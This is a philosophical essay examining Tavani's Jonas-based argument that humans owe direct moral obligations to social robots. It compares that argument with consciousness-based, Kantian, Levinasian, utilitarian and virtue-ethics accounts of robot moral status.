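Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, argues that consciousness is necessary for moral status but not sufficient. If a machine experienced colours but didn't prefer any of them, we would not wrong it by changing the colour or switching it off, because nothing would be good or bad from its point of view. But a thing with no experiences can't have good or bad ones, so he thinks we have no direct duties to social robots unless they become conscious. We may still have other reasons to treat them well.

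Tavani could reply that nobody knows how to tell whether a robot is conscious. Mosakas accepts that any inference from structure and behaviour to a mind may be wrong, but he denies that this justifies the extreme doubt that leaves each of us sure only of our own mind. His view seems right, although it gives little help in judging whether a machine is conscious when its structure is very unlike a brain.

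A better reply would use Tavani's point about degrees. He could say that the stronger the evidence that a robot can suffer, the more consideration we owe it. David would then deserve a lot of consideration and Paro very little. This is a sensible policy, but Mosakas could accept it too, because consciousness would still be the criterion.

To disagree with Mosakas on the main point, Tavani has to say that a robot with no experiences can be a moral patient. The argument from Jonas might allow this. But if it does, Tavani doesn't need the comparison with animals, since the reason for that comparison was that animals can suffer.

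### Agents that are not patients

Tavani's argument requires that some moral patients are not moral agents. Most philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Tavani notes that "Power", presumably the philosopher Thomas Powers, suggests some robots might be agents without being patients, but Tavani doesn't pursue the idea.

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to cause harm or benefit to a moral patient. Suppose a computer kills someone during normal operation because of its own internal states, not a bug. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call it a moral agent, and he denies that these states have to be conscious. His definition requires the victim to be a moral patient but leaves open whether the computer is one.

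In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) imagine a future system that isn't conscious but can recognise moral considerations and weigh competing principles in a wide range of new situations. They suggest that it might count as a limited moral agent. It would not be a moral patient, because on their view a patient must be able to consciously register that its interests are going well or badly.

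Floridi and Sanders dismissed such agents because nothing could affect them. But people could damage or delete the system that Formosa and colleagues describe, though it wouldn't have any interests of the relevant kind for them to harm. The two sides define a patient differently, since Floridi and Sanders do not require a patient to have a conscious stake in what happens to it.

Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if moral agency were possible without consciousness. They do not claim to have shown that it is, and anyone who agrees with Himma can reject the assumption. If Formosa and colleagues are right, though, a robot's skill at moral reasoning is no evidence that we owe it anything. This supports Tavani's decision to treat agency and patiency as separate questions.

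Formosa and colleagues think that analogies like Tavani's comparison with animals fail because many animals are conscious and artificial systems are not. They admit that ecosystems may be a problem for their own consciousness requirement, since some people regard ecosystems as moral patients even though they are not conscious.

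## The argument from Hans Jonas for duties to social robots

Tavani uses the comparison with animals to argue only that a robot like David *might* be a moral patient. He turns to the philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) for a reason to think that people actually owe such robots something. Jonas developed his ethics of technology before robotic pets were on the market.

### New powers and new objects of concern

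Jonas, a student of Martin Heidegger, came to ethics late. He published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979, when he was 76. The book is long and difficult, but according to Chacón Aguirre's *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* (2023), it sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone. Jonas had already set out the book's starting point in a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972).

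Jonas argues that earlier moral thinkers assumed people could not do lasting damage to nature. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, a chorus marvels at humans who plough the earth year after year, but it calls the earth deathless and unwearied. If nothing people did could injure nature, how they treated it was not a moral question. Ethics was about how people treated each other, mainly those living at the same time and nearby. Modern technology has made this view of ethics too narrow. People can now ruin the planet for everyone, including generations not yet born, so Jonas holds them responsible for the biosphere and the future of humanity. His new imperative is to act in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He addresses it to public policy, since private conduct rarely has effects on that scale.

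Tavani takes from this the ideas that technology gives people new powers to act and that it adds new objects of moral concern. He had already cited Jonas on the second idea in 2011, in the notes to his review of *Moral Machines*, directly after reporting Floridi and Sanders's claim that all "information entities" are moral patients. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, quote Floridi as saying that all entities have intrinsic moral value as informational objects, which would presumably include even a spreadsheet. In 2018 Tavani mentions this proposal as a further extension of Jonas's thinking, but he wants a result that covers only social robots.

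Tavani also gives new objects a bigger role than Jonas did. He writes that these objects have, in Jonas's words, "opened up a whole new dimension of ethical relevance". Jonas also uses the phrase in his 1972 lecture, but there he says that the novel character of our *actions* opens up this dimension, and he treats the addition of new objects as the less radical change. This matters because a new technology can raise grave moral questions without our having any duties to it. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed what people can do to each other, but we have no duties to the weapons themselves.

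### Two versions of the argument

To apply Jonas's work to robots, Tavani uses Heidegger's idea that human existence is "being-in-the-world". On this view, people's existence consists in being involved with a world, rather than coming before that involvement. Jonas adds that this world is now technological.

The argument comes from Lloyd Carr, who took several of Jonas's courses at the New School in New York around 1970. Tavani urged him to write up his thoughts, and in February 2018 Carr posted them as *On What Grounds Might We Have Moral Obligations to Robots?*, which he calls a preliminary sketch. Tavani's paper appeared soon afterwards and, with Carr's permission, condenses his seven steps into three chained arguments.

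| Step | Carr | Tavani |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans have moral obligations to each other | Humans have *direct* moral obligations to each other |
| 2 | Human existence is being-in-the-world | The same |
| 3 | So humans have obligations to human being-in-the-world | So humans have direct obligations to human beings-in-the-world |
| 4 | Being-in-the-world is being-in-the-technological-world | The same, with "now" added |
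| 5 | So humans have obligations to being-in-the-technological-world | So humans have direct obligations to it |
| 6 | Social robots are an increasingly significant and integral part of the technological world | The same, without "integral" |
| 7 | So humans have obligations to social robots | So humans have direct obligations to social robots |

Tavani's main change is to add the word "direct". A direct obligation is owed to the robot itself, while an indirect one concerns the robot but is owed to somebody else. Carr doesn't specify which kind he means in his premises, and he says at the start that robots might have moral status "directly or indirectly".

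The two authors also ask different questions. Carr first *assumes* that social robots have moral status and then asks what could account for it. Being-in-the-world is one of four candidates, alongside the robots' resemblance to humans, their value to people, and Darling's view that people feel morally constrained once they perceive a robot as having a mind. If the argument fails, Carr can fall back on one of the others. Tavani has no such assumption to rely on, so the same seven steps have to prove that we have the obligations. (Carr blurs the difference himself when he writes that it "follows" from the argument that social robots have moral status.)

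Carr's example of what an obligation to a robot might involve is that people should not intentionally damage a social robot without sufficient reason. Tavani gives no comparable example.

### From people to their technology

The first three steps do little more than redescribe people. If "human beings-in-the-world" just means human beings, we certainly have obligations to them. Step 4 is also plausible as a description of modern life.

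The argument first goes wrong at step 5, which omits the word "human". An obligation to people who live in a certain way becomes an obligation to a way of living. Step 6 then shifts again, to the technological world, meaning the machines and systems themselves.

Suppose a woman depends on an insulin pump. Other people have a strong duty not to smash it, because she could die, but they owe this duty to her. If her doctor replaces the pump with a better model and throws the old one away, nobody has wronged the pump. Her dependence on the pump gives us duties *concerning* it, which are the sort of indirect duties that Tavani wants to improve on.

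A follower of Heidegger might object that this example separates the woman from her world, which the phrase "being-in-the-world" is supposed to rule out. But people are just as inseparable from the air they breathe, and Jonas himself thought that every organism constantly exchanges material with its environment. If our obligations to people extended to whatever is inseparable from them, we would have direct obligations to oxygen.

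Carr deliberately leaves open why people have obligations to each other, adding "whatever the origins of such obligations" to his first premise, but knowing the reason would help to determine whether the obligations extend to technology. If people have them because they can suffer, the obligations extend to other things that can suffer, and likewise if the reason is that people can reason. The importance of technology in people's lives does not extend the obligations to technology in either case.

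### From the technological world to a robot

Even if we had direct obligations to the technological world, it would not follow that we had them to each of its parts. A forester with a duty to preserve a forest may still cut down healthy trees to stop a disease from spreading.

In 1972 Jonas said it was no longer senseless to ask whether the biosphere "as a whole and in its parts" has a moral claim on us in its own right, though he did not answer the question in that lecture. The parts he had in mind belong to the living world, so we can give a reason to care about them that does not depend on the whole. A robot's place in the technological world is not such a reason.

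The same argument also works for a power grid:

1. Humans have direct obligations to being-in-the-technological-world.
2. Power grids are an increasingly significant part of the technological world.
3. So humans have direct obligations to power grids.

The second premise is, if anything, more plausible than the corresponding premise about social robots. Hospitals, water supplies and robots that need charging all depend on the grid. Yet hardly anyone thinks an engineer can wrong a grid by switching off part of it. Nuclear weapons are also a significant part of the technological world, and Jonas uses them as one of his main examples of what makes modern technology dangerous.

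The appeal to significance has another odd result. If social robots deserve consideration because they play an increasing part in our world, they would seem to deserve less if people lost interest in them. An animal's claim not to suffer, by contrast, does not depend on how many people keep that kind of animal.

### Tavani's answer about scope

Anonymous reviewers worried that Tavani's argument might give moral status to everything in the technological world. Tavani replies that his argument covers only social robots that can also qualify as moral patients.

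The reply excludes the power grid, but only by adding a condition that appears in none of the three arguments. If the arguments are meant to show that social robots are moral patients, Tavani cannot limit them to robots that already are, because that assumes their conclusion. If he has shown in some other way that a robot is a moral patient, presumably by pointing to its sentience, we already have a reason to give it consideration and do not need the argument from Jonas.

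Requiring a robot to be both sentient and significant in the technological world would avoid the circle, but this seems too strict. Suppose an engineer built a robot that could suffer, kept it in a cellar and told nobody. It would still be wrong to torture the robot, even though it would play no significant part in anyone's world.

Tavani might instead say that sentience determines which things are moral patients, while Jonas explains why our duties to them are direct. This fits the structure of the paper, which treats the criterion for moral consideration and the rationale for it as separate questions. But it leaves little for Jonas to explain. If a robot can suffer, that is reason enough to think we owe it to the robot not to make it suffer.

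### Carr's own objection

Carr raises a problem that Tavani does not discuss. In Jonas's account, technology increases human power over nature, so social robots are like tools that "do our bidding". But engineers design these robots to be autonomous, and Carr thinks autonomy is a central requirement for them to have moral status. The robots therefore seem to be both instruments of human power and independent of human control.

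Carr is concerned with machines that work as intended, whereas Jonas worries that technology as a whole may escape our control, as it would if greenhouse gases reached a level at which nobody could stop further warming. Carr considers whether the limits on a robot's autonomy ease the tension. A military drone might choose among options within its mission but, unlike a human operator, could not decide to do something unrelated. He concludes that this reduces the tension but does not remove it.

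Something can be both useful and autonomous without contradiction. Guide dogs and human nurses extend other people's powers and also act on their own. But a guide dog's usefulness is not why we think it matters morally, and it keeps its claim to good treatment after it retires. So Carr's objection works better as a question about which of the two features gives a robot its moral status. If the answer is autonomy, the seven steps leave out the most important premise, since none of them mentions it. Even then, the autonomy would have to be more than the functional kind Tavani grants to some artificial agents, or a bank's fraud-checking program might also qualify for moral status.

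### The rationales Tavani rejects

Tavani compares his rationale with four others, all of which he finds inadequate, though he says a detailed critique of Gerdes and Gunkel is beyond the scope of his paper.

Gerdes draws on Kant's distinction between duties *to* others and duties *with regard to* non-humans. On her reading, our duties with regard to animals rest on duties to ourselves, so a man who kicks his dog violates a duty to himself. She applies this reasoning to robots with which people can form social relations. Tavani finds it insufficient because he thinks our obligations to social robots are direct.

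He nevertheless counts Gerdes as an ally who also regards social robots as moral patients. Harris and Anthis cite her among those who argue against moral consideration for artificial entities because of its possible effects on human society. Their classification better fits her worries about the "as if", though her Kantian view restricts how people may treat robots.

Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when one person meets another's face and feels its demand. Gunkel admits that Levinas meant human faces, but argues that a machine can "take on a face" too. Critics have questioned this step. According to Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix*, which summarises the works Harris and Anthis reviewed, Coeckelbergh complained in 2013 that Gunkel does not explain how machines have a face. Toivakainen argued in 2016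 that our responsibility with artefacts is to ourselves and the kinds of people we are.

Tavani prefers Jonas's framework because it explicitly includes non-human entities. But future generations are human, and nature is not an artefact, so Tavani also has to extend the framework to include robots. Environmental ethics offers little support for this extension. *Consider the Xenobot* describes environmental ethicists as united in excluding non-living artefacts from the moral universe, although it argues that they are mistaken.

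Tavani says that a utilitarian would treat robots well because this benefits society, and so would not focus on the robot itself. Some utilitarian arguments do take this form, such as one Carr sketches based on the value of robots to people. Carr notes that it gives no clear answer when a robot carer helps an elderly person but puts a human carer out of work. But a utilitarian can also count the robot's own suffering, as Bentham did with animals. The Sentience Institute appendix lists a 2011 utilitarian argument by Vize that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral consideration. If David can suffer, this view gives a reason to treat him well for his own sake.

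**Virtue ethics.** Tavani's description is fairer here. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2020), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, argue that abusing a robot is wrong because it encourages vices in the abuser. They accept that virtue theory alone does not specify which machines deserve consideration, so they add a theory of social recognition. On their view, social robots differ from other artefacts because they tend to form a relationship of "pseudo-recognition" with their users. Pseudo-recognition may not matter this much, but it does distinguish a social robot from a power grid.

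### Whether enhanced powers make a difference

Tavani objects that utilitarians and virtue ethicists value robots for what they do for people, and he thinks his own rationale avoids this. In his view, a social robot qualifies for moral consideration because it *coexists* with humans in the technological world and gives them new powers to act. It therefore enhances human nature and is not merely a means to some other human end.

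But giving people new powers is something robots do for people. A hearing aid enhances its wearer's abilities, and arguably even changes how the wearer exists in the world, but this does not give it a moral claim. Carr is more candid about this, since in his version of the argument social robots have moral status "as technological enhancements of human power".

Coexistence looks more promising because two things can coexist without either serving the other, but it is very close to the relational account, which Tavani has already rejected. Coeckelbergh likewise says that robots are part of our form of life and that we should take this into consideration. When a reviewer pointed out the overlap, Tavani answered that his approach differs because it emphasises how social robots enhance our ability to act. So he can distinguish his view from the relational account only by appealing to what robots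 do for us.

### What gives something a claim in Jonas's ethics

Jonas relates power to responsibility in nearly the opposite way to Tavani. Jonas says we are responsible for the biosphere because we have power *over* it and can damage it. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes this as a reversal of older ideas of responsibility, in which the weak answered to the powerful, such as God or a sovereign. In Jonas, the powerful have to justify themselves to the vulnerable, and his model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn child. Tavani's robots appear mainly on the side of the powerful, as things that increase people's power.

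Jonas also had a theory of why living things matter. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, explains that for Jonas every organism is an end in itself because it works to keep itself alive, so its continued existence is a value for it. A plant dies if it stops taking in material, whereas a robot can be switched off for a year without harm.

*The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) quotes Jonas as saying that individuality, in any serious sense, is "an organic and only an organic phenomenon". Such an individual has to keep itself in existence by its own continual activity. This seems to exclude David as well as Paro, although Jonas says he is going by the available evidence, which leaves some room for a future machine that maintains itself as an organism does. Chacón Aguirre adds that Jonas may have been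 willing to ascribe some freedom or mind even to non-organic matter, but that would not help Tavani much, because it would apply to ordinary appliances as well as robots.

Jonas's theory has its own difficulties. Chacón Aguirre accepts that the sight of a newborn may show us directly that we ought to care for it, but doubts that this can support a duty to care for every living thing. Jonas's theory would still give Tavani a better argument than the one he uses. He could ask whether anything is at stake *for the robot* when we damage it. This test would exclude power grids without a special restriction, but it would probably exclude current social robots too, and it would commit him to a form of the property account.

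Tavani could reply that he is applying Jonas's framework, not interpreting everything Jonas wrote. He does not defend the framework as a complete ethical theory, and he allows that it may have hidden problems. That is reasonable, but if he sets aside Jonas's reasons for extending duties to nature, he needs his own reasons for extending them to robots, and the three linked arguments do not provide any.

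### How later writers have described it

Later writers have rarely discussed the argument in detail. Köhler, for example, does not examine the appeal to Jonas. In their review of 294 works on the moral consideration of artificial entities, Harris and Anthis describe the discussion of "being-in-the-technological-world" as arguably an alternative moral framework, and note that it is less widely cited than the work of Coeckelbergh, Gunkel and Floridi. They also cite Tavani on the definition of robots and on whether "rights" is the best term. In their appendix, they report his conclusion cautiously, saying that humans "may" have a direct duty to social robots. Neither the review nor its appendix mentions Jonas or assesses the steps of Tavani's argument.

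Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk come closest to a rebuttal, though their 2020 paper, which the Sentience Institute appendix summarises, is about robot rights in general. They also start from the idea that human existence is embodied and involved in a social world, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that because robots are artefacts that emerge from human existence and mediate it, robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights. Birhane and van Dijk would rather philosophers worked on machine bias, the exploitation of workers and the loss of privacy.

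Their conclusion does not follow from this premise alone either, since a guide dog mediates its owner's dealings with the world and still has its own interests. How closely a thing is involved in human life seems to determine very little about whether we owe it anything.
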